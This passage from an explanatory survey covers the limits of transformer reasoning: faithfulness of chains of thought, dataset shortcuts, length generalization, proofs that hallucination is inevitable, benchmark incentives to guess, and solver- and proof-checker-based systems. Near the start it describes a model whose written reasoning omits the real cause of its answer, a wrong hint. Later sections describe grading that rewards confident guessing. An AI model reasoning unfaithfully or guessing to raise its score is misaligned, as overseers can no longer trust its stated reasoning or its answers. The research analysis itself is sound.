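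These results suggest that, once the chain ends, the model mostly finds an answer that is already there. They show that the answer depends on the chain, but not that the chain's wording faithfully describes how the model reached it. He and colleagues note that their theorems don't require the wording to be faithful or even readable. For example, a model could compute parity just as well by writing "red" for even and "blue" for odd.

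A readable chain can also leave out the real reason for the answer. Suppose a model reads a professor's wrong suggestion and then writes a calculation with an error that leads to the suggested answer. The answer might well depend on the calculation, so that erasing it would change the answer, but the calculation doesn't mention the suggestion that caused the error.

### Shortcuts in the training data

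Even if suitable weights exist, training may settle on a shortcut that happens to fit the examples. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) describes one such shortcut in logic problems that give facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows. In its randomly generated problems, the statement was provable well over half the time when there were more than 40 rules, so a model could often guess correctly from the number of rules alone.

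Problems with more rules will tend to have more provable statements in other datasets too, because adding a rule can make an unprovable statement provable but never the reverse. If the statement is provable in 70% of a dataset's long problems, a model can get 70% of those problems right by counting the rules, without applying any.

The researchers could remove this correlation by balancing the dataset, but others remain. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) reports an even stronger correlation in problems from the same generator, between the right answer and how often the queried statement appears in the problem. A high score on new problems from that generator therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to reason, because it can use the same correlation to answer them.

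### Problems longer than those in training

One way to detect a shortcut is to test length generalization, meaning success on problems longer than those seen in training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary training can produce length generalization on a simple task, in which the model reads statements that each define one variable in terms of another and writes out the values in order.

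Suppose the values are the numbers 0 to 5, arranged in a circle so that 0 follows 5. Given "$b = a + 3$", "$c = b + 1$" and "$a = 2$", the model should write that $b$ is 5 and $c$ is 0. To find $c$, it has to locate the statement about $c$ and the value it just wrote for $b$, then add 1.

The proof concerns a transformer with one layer and no information about token positions. After training on problems of one and two steps, it can solve much longer ones, up to a length that grows as a power of the vocabulary size. The small network has learned the additions, which don't depend on length, so the only risk is that attention becomes diluted. If the score of the right statement exceeds the score of each of $m$ irrelevant statements by $s$, its share of the attention is:

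$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + m}$$

With $e^s = 1{,}000$, the relevant statement receives 99% of the attention when there are ten irrelevant statements, but 50% when there are a thousand. Training that focuses attention more sharply therefore lets the model handle longer problems.

If the steps are rearrangements instead of additions, the model generalizes only to problems a constant factor longer than those in training. Only one addition on the circle takes 2 to 5, but 24 of the 120 rearrangements of five items move the item in position 2 to position 5, so an irrelevant statement often gives the right value. The training signal for concentrating attention on the right statement is therefore weaker. Huang and colleagues prove that repeated self-training can overcome this limit on length. In each round, the model solves problems twice as long as before, then trains on its own written solutions, so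 ten rounds extend the length about a thousandfold.

Tracking rearrangements of five or more items lies outside TC0 if TC0 is smaller than NC1, so this proof covers learnability as well as expressivity. But it relies on strong simplifications: most attention weights stay at zero, training adjusts the attention and the small network separately, and accuracy is measured with the correct earlier values supplied at each step.

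In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They considered an idealized learner that looks for the simplest transformer fitting all the training examples up to some length. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions, this learner is guaranteed to generalize to longer chains only on problems within TC0. Written steps would then not widen the range of problems it can reliably learn from short examples.

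They identify two obstacles: copying or looking up symbols at arbitrary positions in a long text, and finding the latest of several values. If a chain records that a variable was 0, then 1, then 0, then 1, the model has to identify the last entry, and attention has no general way to do this at every length.

Kraus and colleagues remedy both problems. They give every position in the input a unique label, a "signpost", which the chain can refer to, and they have the chain record changes instead of values. If a variable starts at 0 and the chain contains "0 to 1" twice and "1 to 0" once, the variable must now be 1. The model only has to compare two counts, which attention can do regardless of the order of the changes. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, using a chain whose length is proportional to the machine's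 running time.

| | Huang and colleagues | Kraus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Following a value through a series of named variables | Any computation with written steps |
| Learner | One-layer transformer with simplified training | Idealized learner that finds the simplest fit |
| Vocabulary | Grows with the problem | Fixed for the barrier, unlimited for the remedy |
| Obstacle | Irrelevant statements draw attention away | Arbitrary lookup, and finding the latest value |
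| Way round it | Self-training on longer and longer problems | Signposts and recorded changes |

The vocabulary in Huang and colleagues' task resolves the apparent contradiction, because every step has its own variable name, and these names serve the same purpose as signposts. A real model has a fixed vocabulary but also a fixed context length, so a large enough set of signposts could cover every problem that fits in the context. The theorem also doesn't rule out modest gains in length, since it doesn't specify how much longer the problems must be before the learner fails.

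A better format helps even with parity, which is inside TC0. In the usual running calculation, the model has to find the right bit at each step. In Kraus and colleagues' version, it alternates "even" and "odd" until it has written more tokens than there are ones in the string. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer.

The researchers trained six-layer transformers on problems of up to 30 symbols and tested them on problems of up to 60. On parity, the alternating format stayed accurate at twice the training length, while the usual format failed. On rearrangements of five items, signposts worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding recorded changes improved this further. These are best-case results because the researchers reported the three best training runs, chosen partly by performance on longer problems.

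Signposts also generally helped Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. These models reasoned in writing from examples in the prompt and had no further training, so the improvement came from the format alone.

### Layers instead of written steps

If written steps help by adding depth, more layers might replace some of them. Vompa and Tammet tested this by training small Llama-style transformers from scratch on the logic problems with facts and if-then rules. The training problems had up to 30 statements and needed up to six rounds of applying the rules. The models learned both to answer directly and to write out the proof.

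To discourage shortcuts, the researchers made pairs of almost identical problems with opposite answers. This reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the right answer from 0.277 to 0.019, and between the number of times the queried statement appeared and the right answer from 0.431 to 0.078.

Learning to write proofs improved the direct answers of eight-layer models by an average of 19 percentage points on problems from a different generator that were no deeper than those seen in training. The direct answers could not draw on the written proof, so the benefit must have come from changes to the weights during training. Increasing the layers from 8 to 128 then closed the gap between direct answers and written proofs up to the training depth of six, but written proofs still did better on deeper problems.

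The number of layers is surprisingly high. In principle, each layer can apply all the rules whose conditions are already met, so about six layers should be enough for six rounds. Eight-layer models answered 95% of the deepest problems correctly when these came from the same generator as the training data, but only 62% when they came from the other generator, where guessing gives 50%. Vompa and Tammet can't fully explain why so many more layers were needed. If eight layers can in theory express a solution that works across generators, the extra layers must make it easier for training to find one.

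Unlike a chatbot, these models were given a label for each token's logical role and could read the whole problem in both directions. The result therefore shows that depth can replace written steps on small, clearly marked problems, but it does not yet show this for ordinary language.

### Explaining a rule and carrying it out

A model can sometimes describe the right method but seem unable to use it. Asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 is larger. Asked how to compare decimals, it described the procedure correctly and worked through the same comparison without a mistake. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports this example and a similar one from GPT-4o, and argues that such failures are built into language models. The analysis covers models used without external tools or explicit prompts to reason step by step.

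Zhang gives three causes. A token's vector blends all the contexts in which it occurs, so the model doesn't reliably treat "9.11" as a decimal. The small networks in each layer can only approximate exact operations such as multiplication. And training on next-token prediction doesn't connect a description of a procedure with carrying it out. Zhang concludes that these models cannot execute such procedures reliably, whatever their size or training data.

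Only the claim about the small networks is purely about architecture. The other two concern the training text and the training objective, and Zhang elsewhere attributes the problem to the combination of architecture and training. The evidence comes from the vectors, layers and answers of trained models from the Llama 2, Claude and GPT-4 families. All of them are transformers that learned to predict ordinary text, so comparing them can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Separating them would require training the same architecture differently, or training a different architecture on the same text.

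The small transformers in He and colleagues' study provide part of that comparison. They have the same basic design but different training, and they carried out 128 rearrangements in writing with 100.0% accuracy. Working in writing lets approximate networks produce exact results because choosing a whole token at each step removes small inaccuracies, as in Raju and Netrapalli's account of noise. The result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that the architecture prevents exact execution, but the task has only 60 possible states, so it doesn't prove that a transformer can do all arithmetic reliably.

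Zhang's basic observation still holds, and it extends to reasoning models. In the Apple experiments, giving the models the procedure for Tower of Hanoi did not improve their accuracy. Zhang expects reasoning models to have the same limits, but leaves testing this to future work. He regards written steps as a way to work around those limits rather than remove them.

The decimal example itself points towards training. GPT-4o justified its answer by mentioning software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9.

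## Proofs that some errors can never be removed

Zhang argues from the behaviour of trained models that language models can't carry out procedures reliably. Three other papers argue mathematically that some errors, which they call hallucinations, will survive any amount of training. The word usually means plausible but false statements, but each paper defines it differently, and its conclusion depends heavily on that definition.

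### A wrong answer for every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Their argument has three premises:

1. A language model is a program that returns an answer to every question, and a program can list all the models under consideration.
2. Every question has exactly one correct answer, and any other answer is a hallucination.
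3. Any computable function, meaning one that some program can calculate, may determine which answers are correct.

Suppose the list begins with these three models:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | **yes** |

We now define the correct answers as the reverse of those on the diagonal: "no" to Question 1, "yes" to Question 2 and "no" to Question 3. Each model is then wrong about the question with its own number. This also works for an infinite list. The correct answers are computable because a program can run each model on its own question and reverse the result.

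Further training doesn't help, because every stage of training has its own row. If Model 1 learns the right answer to Question 1, it becomes a different model further down the list, which is wrong about some other question. A chain of thought doesn't help either, because a model that reasons in writing is still a program. If more than two answers are possible, the correct answer to each question can also differ from the answers of every model up to that row. Model 3 is then wrong about Question 3 and every question after it.

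The proof doesn't depend on attention, layers or tokens. It applies to every program that answers questions, so it can't show that transformers are worse than any other design.

The proof also starts with the models and then defines the correct answers so that every model gets some wrong, so it doesn't show that every model must fail at a task people care about. If a task's correct answers are computable, some program gets them all right. For syllogisms, a short table of valid forms would be enough. Xu and colleagues extend their result to real models on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. But this shows only that there is some function each model gets wrong, not that anyone will ever ask about that function.

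They do list some more natural problems. One is writing out every string of length $n$ in a two-letter alphabet, which takes any computer at least $2^n$ steps. Another is checking arguments with "all" and "some", which is undecidable, so no computer can do it correctly in every case.

Later papers have strengthened the theorem, not always carefully. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists all computable models and constructs a computable function that none of them computes correctly. If any computable function counts as a model, no such function can exist, because it would be on the list and have to differ from itself. The argument does work for narrower lists, such as all programs that run in polynomial time, which include today's language models.

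*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that there is a single set of acceptable answers for which every language model errs on infinitely many inputs. As the title indicates, infinitely many errors can still be negligible. A model with a large enough stored table could correctly answer every question of up to 1,000 words. It might still be wrong about infinitely many longer questions, but that wouldn't matter to users who never ask them.

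Xu and colleagues mention two exceptions. Their theorem about individual models doesn't apply if a model gets information about the correct answers from outside its training examples, for instance from a database or a calculator. A model that never answers also doesn't hallucinate, but once it answers a question it hasn't seen in training, its answer is wrong under some possible set of correct answers.

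### A limited amount of computation per token

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue from running time instead:

1. To produce a token, a transformer performs about $N^2d$ operations, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the input and $d$ is the length of its vectors. This number doesn't depend on what the question is.
2. Some tasks need more operations than that. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.
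3. A prompt can contain such a task.

They conclude that a language model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when a task of size $n < N$ takes at least $n^3$ steps.

To illustrate the first premise, they measured Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts of 17 tokens. The model performed about 109 billion operations whether the prompt asked for an explanation of renewable energy or for the solution to an equation. That is far more than the 4,913 steps needed for a task of size 17 that takes $n^3$ steps. By the formula in the first premise, $n^3$ can exceed $N^2d$ only if $n$ is larger than $d$, which is about 3,000 for this model.

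Some of the paper's examples don't support its conclusion. Multiplying two 100 by 100 grids of numbers by the school method takes $100^3$, or one million, multiplications. But the prompt has to contain all 20,000 numbers, so $N$ is at least 20,000 and $N^2d$ is more than a trillion. Sikka and Sikka also consider counting the strings of length $k$ that can be made from $n$ tokens as hard as listing them all, but the count is just $n^k$.

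Their argument about checking answers has a similar weakness. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, they would compare it with every other route, of which there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$. Dynamic programming gives an exact answer in roughly 420 million steps. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so large cases remain impractical. But many answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, checking that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres takes only 20 additions.

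The definition of hallucination also matters here. Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without carrying out the task. They also do not consider that a model could truthfully reply that the task is too large.

The biggest gap in the argument is that the limit applies to each token, and a model can write many tokens. Listing all 1,024 10-letter strings over a two-letter alphabet only requires counting in binary, where a simple rule turns each string into the next. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal's result on chains of thought covers every yes-or-no problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including those that take $n^3$ steps.

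Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, but they describe this as an intuition and leave a rigorous analysis to later work. They argue first that each step still performs a bounded amount of computation and might itself require more. However, every long computation on an ordinary computer consists of small steps, so a bound on each step doesn't limit the whole. Their second objection, that token budgets are far too small for many tasks, is better. Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes more than a million moves, far more than the token limits in the Apple experiments allowed.

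A model that can call a program needs far fewer tokens, because the computer can perform billions of operations before the model writes its next token. The theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns still limits the combined system, as it limits any computer, but the amount of computation in a forward pass no longer sets the limit. Sikka and Sikka recommend combining models with more rigorous methods and accept that several models working together can do more than a single model.

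So the result depends on the computation budget. It limits direct answers to very large problems, but a syllogism takes only a few steps to check.

### Why a well-trained model makes up facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain such errors by how models are trained and how they are graded, and neither part of the explanation depends on the transformer or on predicting one word at a time.

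The part about training compares writing statements with judging them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. One can turn a language model into a judge by treating a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. The judge then faces a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. If it misjudges a share $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ of them, the model's own rate of false statements satisfies

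$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in real text. Training to predict text pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict better by rescaling its probabilities.

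Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is $1/364$. Every date falls just below it, so the judge rejects them all, including the true date, which makes up half the test. The formula gives a minimum error rate of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 99.7\%$, almost exactly the $364/365$ expected from guessing.

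Kalai and colleagues also estimate how common such gaps are. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much a sample had missed by counting the things that appeared in it only once. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others.

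This estimate is for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing one person's doesn't help with another's. A rule for judging one syllogism applies to others with the same form, so the estimate sets no minimum error rate for logic. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, fits logic even less well. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version defines a fact as something that belongs to the distribution of training documents, so a correct conclusion that no such document could contain would count as a hallucination. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by separating valid statements from errors directly.

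However, the general inequality can show the effect of a poor architecture. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. The model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Since it can use only the words "out of", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. This is a structural failure in the strict sense, but transformers don't have this limitation because they can attend to "She" or "He".

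Another of their examples shows how much written reasoning can change a model's answer. When told to give only a number, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" across ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one D, although it left out an E in the spelling.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models". A system with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and output "I don't know" for everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated, because ordinary text doesn't consist mostly of "I don't know". Later training can move a model toward admitting when it has no answer. A model can also reply with a clarifying question when the context doesn't show whether a remark is ironic.

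### When guessing pays

Even if models can learn to abstain, they still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore has an expected score of $1/365$, while abstaining scores zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other, WildBench, gives partial credit.

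Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. For a chosen confidence level $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, while "I don't know" still scores zero. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if its expected score is positive:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses three points. (The paper gives a penalty of two for this case, but its formula gives three.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so the model should abstain. At 75% the expected score is zero, and at 90% it is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = +0.6$.

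Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because ordinary grading still favors a guess over "I don't know" when the search finds nothing. But this incentive doesn't prove that models must guess, since developers can change how they score and train a model without changing its architecture.

### How often current models guess

Models do in fact differ enormously. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual knowledge that measures guessing separately from accuracy. The company Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, defines the hallucination rate as

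$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

In results from October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high reasoning effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The difference in effort settings is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

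The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort.

A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are correct. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its rate is $24/40 = 60\%$. Another answers 40 correctly, gets 3 wrong and declines 57, for a rate of 5%. The model with the higher rate also gives more correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra is similar, since only Claude Fable 5.2 beat it on accuracy.

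The benchmark's main score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores refusals, so these two imaginary models would score almost the same, 36 and 37. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with $t = 0.5$. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. Gemini 4 Carbon now scores 54 on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

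These figures all concern facts in fields such as law, health and software, and none measures logic. A model with a 4% error rate on such facts might still misjudge syllogisms.

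## Solvers, proof checkers and changed architectures

A developer who wants fewer logical errors can repair the model, add checks around it, or narrow the task so that fewer mistakes are possible. Only a repair changes what the model can do. Checks can make a system's answers reliable even if the model makes as many mistakes as before.

### One syllogism, two translations

In a neurosymbolic system, a language model translates a problem into formal logic and an ordinary program solves it. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, describe such a system for syllogisms. One of their test cases is valid despite its absurd conclusion:

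- Some fish are penguins.
- All penguins belong to the class of birds.
- So some birds are fish.

A language model, nearly always Llama 4 Maverick, first fills in a form with the three terms and the type of each statement ("all", "no", "some" or "some … not"). It does this directly, without written reasoning. Software then turns the form into formulas. With $F$ for fish, $P$ for penguins and $B$ for birds, the premises and the conclusion should be:

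$$\exists x\,(F(x)\wedge P(x)), \qquad \forall x\,(P(x)\to B(x)), \qquad \exists x\,(B(x)\wedge F(x))$$

The solver, Z3, checks that the premises can both be true. It then adds the denial of the conclusion, "no bird is a fish", and looks for a situation in which all three statements hold. None exists, because the first premise requires an animal that is both a fish and a penguin, and the second makes that animal a bird. The argument is therefore valid, and the system returns that answer. Believability can't influence Z3, because the formulas contain nothing about real fish.

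In the actual test, the system rejected this argument. Akinfaderin and Diallo trace the error to the phrase "belong to the class of", which led the model to treat "class of birds" as a separate term. The second premise then became $\forall x\,(P(x)\to C(x))$, with $C$ in place of $B$. The premises now imply that the fish that is a penguin is a $C$, but not that it is a $B$, so the conclusion no longer follows. Z3 gave the right answer for these formulas, but it can't detect the translation error because it has no access to the English sentence.

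*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* reports a similar error with another solver, Prover9. The model translated "not composed of computers" using a new term, "noncomputer", instead of the negation of "computer", so Prover9 treated "noncomputer" and "computer" as unrelated terms.

Such errors mostly make valid arguments look invalid. A valid argument depends on its terms matching up, so almost any mistranslation breaks it, but one rarely makes an invalid argument valid. When Z3 decided every case in FregeLogic, the system correctly classified 97.6% of the invalid arguments but only 52.2% of the valid ones.

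FregeLogic therefore uses Z3 only to settle close votes. Five combinations of model and prompt judge each syllogism, some in one word and others after written reasoning. They split three to two on 76 of 960 syllogisms. Z3 overturned the majority in 30 of those cases, correctly in 19 and incorrectly in 11, and accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. The solver here is an external check on the models' answers, and its value depends on how well the syllogisms are translated into formal logic.

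A solver helps more when the model translates better than it reasons. The UFAL-CUNI team used Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model, to judge 500 syllogisms. It judged 84.2% correctly when it worked directly from the English. Accuracy was 95.8% when the model only translated the syllogisms into formulas and Prover9 did the deduction, but 79.2% when the model translated them and then judged the formulas itself.

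The choice of notation also mattered. The team had the model write its formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that is common in training data, and converted them by fixed rules. When the model wrote directly in Prover9's notation, accuracy was 86.0%, and 18% of the formulas contained syntax errors. Syntax errors are the less dangerous kind, because a program can detect a badly formed formula and prompt the model for another.

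### A perfect score with a table of valid forms

Both systems entered a 2026 competition organized by SemEval, a long-running workshop on how well programs handle meaning. The task was to judge syllogisms by their form, regardless of how plausible they were. The first subtask tested systems on 191 English syllogisms.

*YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored a perfect 100 on it without a general-purpose solver. The system identifies the logical form of each argument, partly by matching word patterns and partly with a language model, then looks the form up in a table. Each of the three statements has one of four types, and the term that the premises share can be placed in four ways, so there are $4^3 \times 4 = 256$ forms, of which only 24 are valid.

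At least nine entries scored 100. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) describe one of them in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A", and a program then consults the table. The researchers also tested Gemini without the table, but their description of the setup doesn't specify a reasoning setting.

Other teams trained a model to judge the arguments itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on syllogisms with placeholders in place of the real words. They list structured chain-of-thought among the methods that did not help. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained Flan-T5, a much smaller model, to give a verdict directly from the English text and its translation into logic.

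| System | What decides validity | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YNJTC | Table of forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| ITLC | Table of forms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | The model | 98.4% | 2.1 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with further training | The model | 96.3% | 2.2 | 44.9 |
| FregeLogic | Five votes, with Z3 for close ones | 94.3% | 2.9 | 41.9 |
| UFAL-CUNI | Prover9 | 95.3% | 3.2 | 39.1 |
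| Flan-T5 with further training | The model | 90.6% | 8.6 | 27.8 |

FregeLogic's figures come from repeated trials on the 960 training syllogisms, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

The scores make the differences look much larger than they are. The competition calculated

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{content effect})}$$

and the logarithm rises fastest near zero. According to the leaderboard that Muhamad and colleagues reproduce, two entries that made a single mistake in 191 scored 57.7. Another entry made four mistakes and scored 95.8, because they were spread almost evenly over the four combinations of validity and believability. The UFAL-CUNI team calculated that a system with 98% accuracy and no bias at all would still show an average content effect of 2.3, just by chance. That alone would halve its score.

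The competition's content effect also measures more than the influence of believability. Half of it compares accuracy on valid and invalid arguments, so a general tendency to answer "invalid" counts against a system. When Z3 decided every case, FregeLogic had a content effect of 26, even though it accepted valid arguments about equally often whether their conclusions were believable (50.5%) or not (53.9%).

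Even the gap between 98% and 100% accuracy may have little to do with logic. Muhamad and colleagues give an example in which a plausible conclusion misled Gemini: "No bikes are cars; all bikes are vehicles; so some vehicles are bikes." But if at least one bike exists, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, and several of the table's 24 forms rely on the same kind of assumption. The UFAL-CUNI team found similar test items that the competition labelled invalid because they lack the proper structure of a syllogism. Of the ten test errors the team analysed, six came from such differences of convention and four were clear mistranslations.

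A table of forms therefore reduces the task to one that needs almost no reasoning. It works because syllogisms have so few forms, and it can't handle sentences like "Everyone trusts someone". Another subtask used 12 languages and added irrelevant sentences, so systems also had to find the premises. The method of Muhamad and colleagues reached only 90.6% accuracy on it, partly because Gemini sometimes chose an irrelevant sentence as a premise. The further training of Qwen2.5-7B is closer to a repair, since the model itself judges the argument, but these results cover only syllogisms.

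### How a checker makes unreliable attempts useful

A solver has to find the answer, whereas a proof checker only verifies a proof it is given. In Lean, a widely used language for such proofs, a small program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

Such a checker can produce reliable results from an unreliable model. Suppose that a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 100, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is:

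$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

Without a checker, this would be of little use, because about five correct proofs would be mixed in with 495 wrong ones, and a vote could easily pick a common mistake. The checker identifies the correct proofs even if every other attempt contains the same error.

Repeated attempts help less, though, if their results aren't independent. If the model finds a proof 2% of the time on half of the problems and never on the other half, its average success rate is still 1%, but 500 attempts at each problem will solve only about half of them, and more attempts won't solve the rest.

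Checking also makes long chains of reasoning more reliable. With a 1% error rate per step, a chain of 1,000 steps almost always fails. If a checker tests every step and the model gets three independent tries at each, a step fails only $0.01^3$ of the time, or once in a million, and the whole chain succeeds 99.9% of the time.

Two results from late 2026 show how far this can go. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's theorem on the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. In the standard linear-circuit model, transforming $n$ values takes about $n\sqrt{\log n}$ operations, and no method can use substantially fewer. This limit applies to every possible circuit, so no number of successful examples could have established it. The proof is machine-checked in Lean.

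*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, it first had to fix bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that today's AI systems cannot carry out long deductions. They are weaker evidence about the transformer, because neither company has published the full design of its models. A finished proof also doesn't show how many attempts failed. The checker tests the model's proofs but doesn't change the model's error rate per attempt, unless developers also train the model on the accepted proofs.

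Even a perfect checker wouldn't solve the translation problem from the penguin example. Lean can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to decide whether the statement expresses what they wanted to know. For example, one of Anthropic's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but it doesn't show that the programs compute the right result.

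### Why irony has no comparable checker

Lean works because "correct" has an exact definition that a program can test. Whether "What lovely weather" is ironic depends on what the speaker meant, which may not be clear from the text. A program could check the arithmetic of (RSA)², but not how sure the listener should be that the weather is bad.

Human readers are not an adequate substitute because they often miss sarcasm too, as Oprea and Magdy found. A second language model would lack the same facts about the speaker and might have learned the same misleading cues, so its agreement would be weak evidence.

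Some parts of wordplay are easier to check than others. A pronunciation dictionary can be used to check that "dragon" sounds like "drag on", but not that the sentence gives a reader reason to think of both. For irony, the closest equivalent to a checker is asking the writer or speaker what they meant, which a model can't do when it processes an old forum post.

### Running the same layers repeatedly

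Some researchers change the network itself instead of adding checks. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers several times before producing an output, which gives it more consecutive steps without more weights. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudoku puzzles.

Their network has four layers and only about 800,000 weights. It fills in puzzles over many calls, without writing any text. The researchers trained versions that ran the four layers a different number of times in each call:

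| Runs through the layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% |
| 2 | 93.4% |
| 4 | 99.7% |
| 8 | 99.98% |
| 16 | 99.94% |

More runs also require more computation during training, which might explain the improvement, so the researchers trained the single-run version for longer. It solved 89.1% of the puzzles with the same total computation as the 16-run version, and 96.6% with four times as much.

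Ordinary depth worked nearly as well as looping. A network with 16 separate layers and four times as many weights solved 99.7% with the same training computation, but it gave 17 wrong answers on 12,288 puzzles, while the looped network gave none on 30,720. A network with four wider layers and the same number of weights as the 16-layer one solved only 61.5%. The gain on these puzzles comes from more consecutive steps, which looping provides without adding weights.

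Looping alone doesn't lift the theoretical limit on a forward pass. Running four layers sixteen times amounts to 64 layers, which is still a fixed number, so a single call remains within TC0. The number of runs would have to grow with the length of the input to escape that bound. The bound doesn't matter for ordinary Sudoku, because every puzzle is the same size.

### Deduction on a grid of possibilities

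The full design adds a record of what the network has ruled out. Many people solve Sudoku by writing the possible digits in each cell and crossing them out as they rule them out. The Lattice Deduction Transformer does the same with $9 \times 9 \times 9 = 729$ yes-or-no entries, one for each digit in each cell. A lattice here is a mathematical ordering of such partial records, from "anything is possible" down to "nothing is possible".

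Let $a$ be the current record and $p$ the puzzle. An ideal step of deduction would be:

$$\text{ded}_p(a) = \alpha\big(\gamma(a)\cap \lVert p\rVert\big)$$

Here $\gamma(a)$ is the set of all completed grids that the record still allows, $\lVert p\rVert$ is the set of the puzzle's solutions, and $\alpha$ turns the grids in both sets back into a list of possible digits for each cell. In other words, a digit survives only if some remaining solution uses it. A proper Sudoku has one solution, so the ideal step would solve it immediately. The transformer learns only an approximation and needs several rounds:

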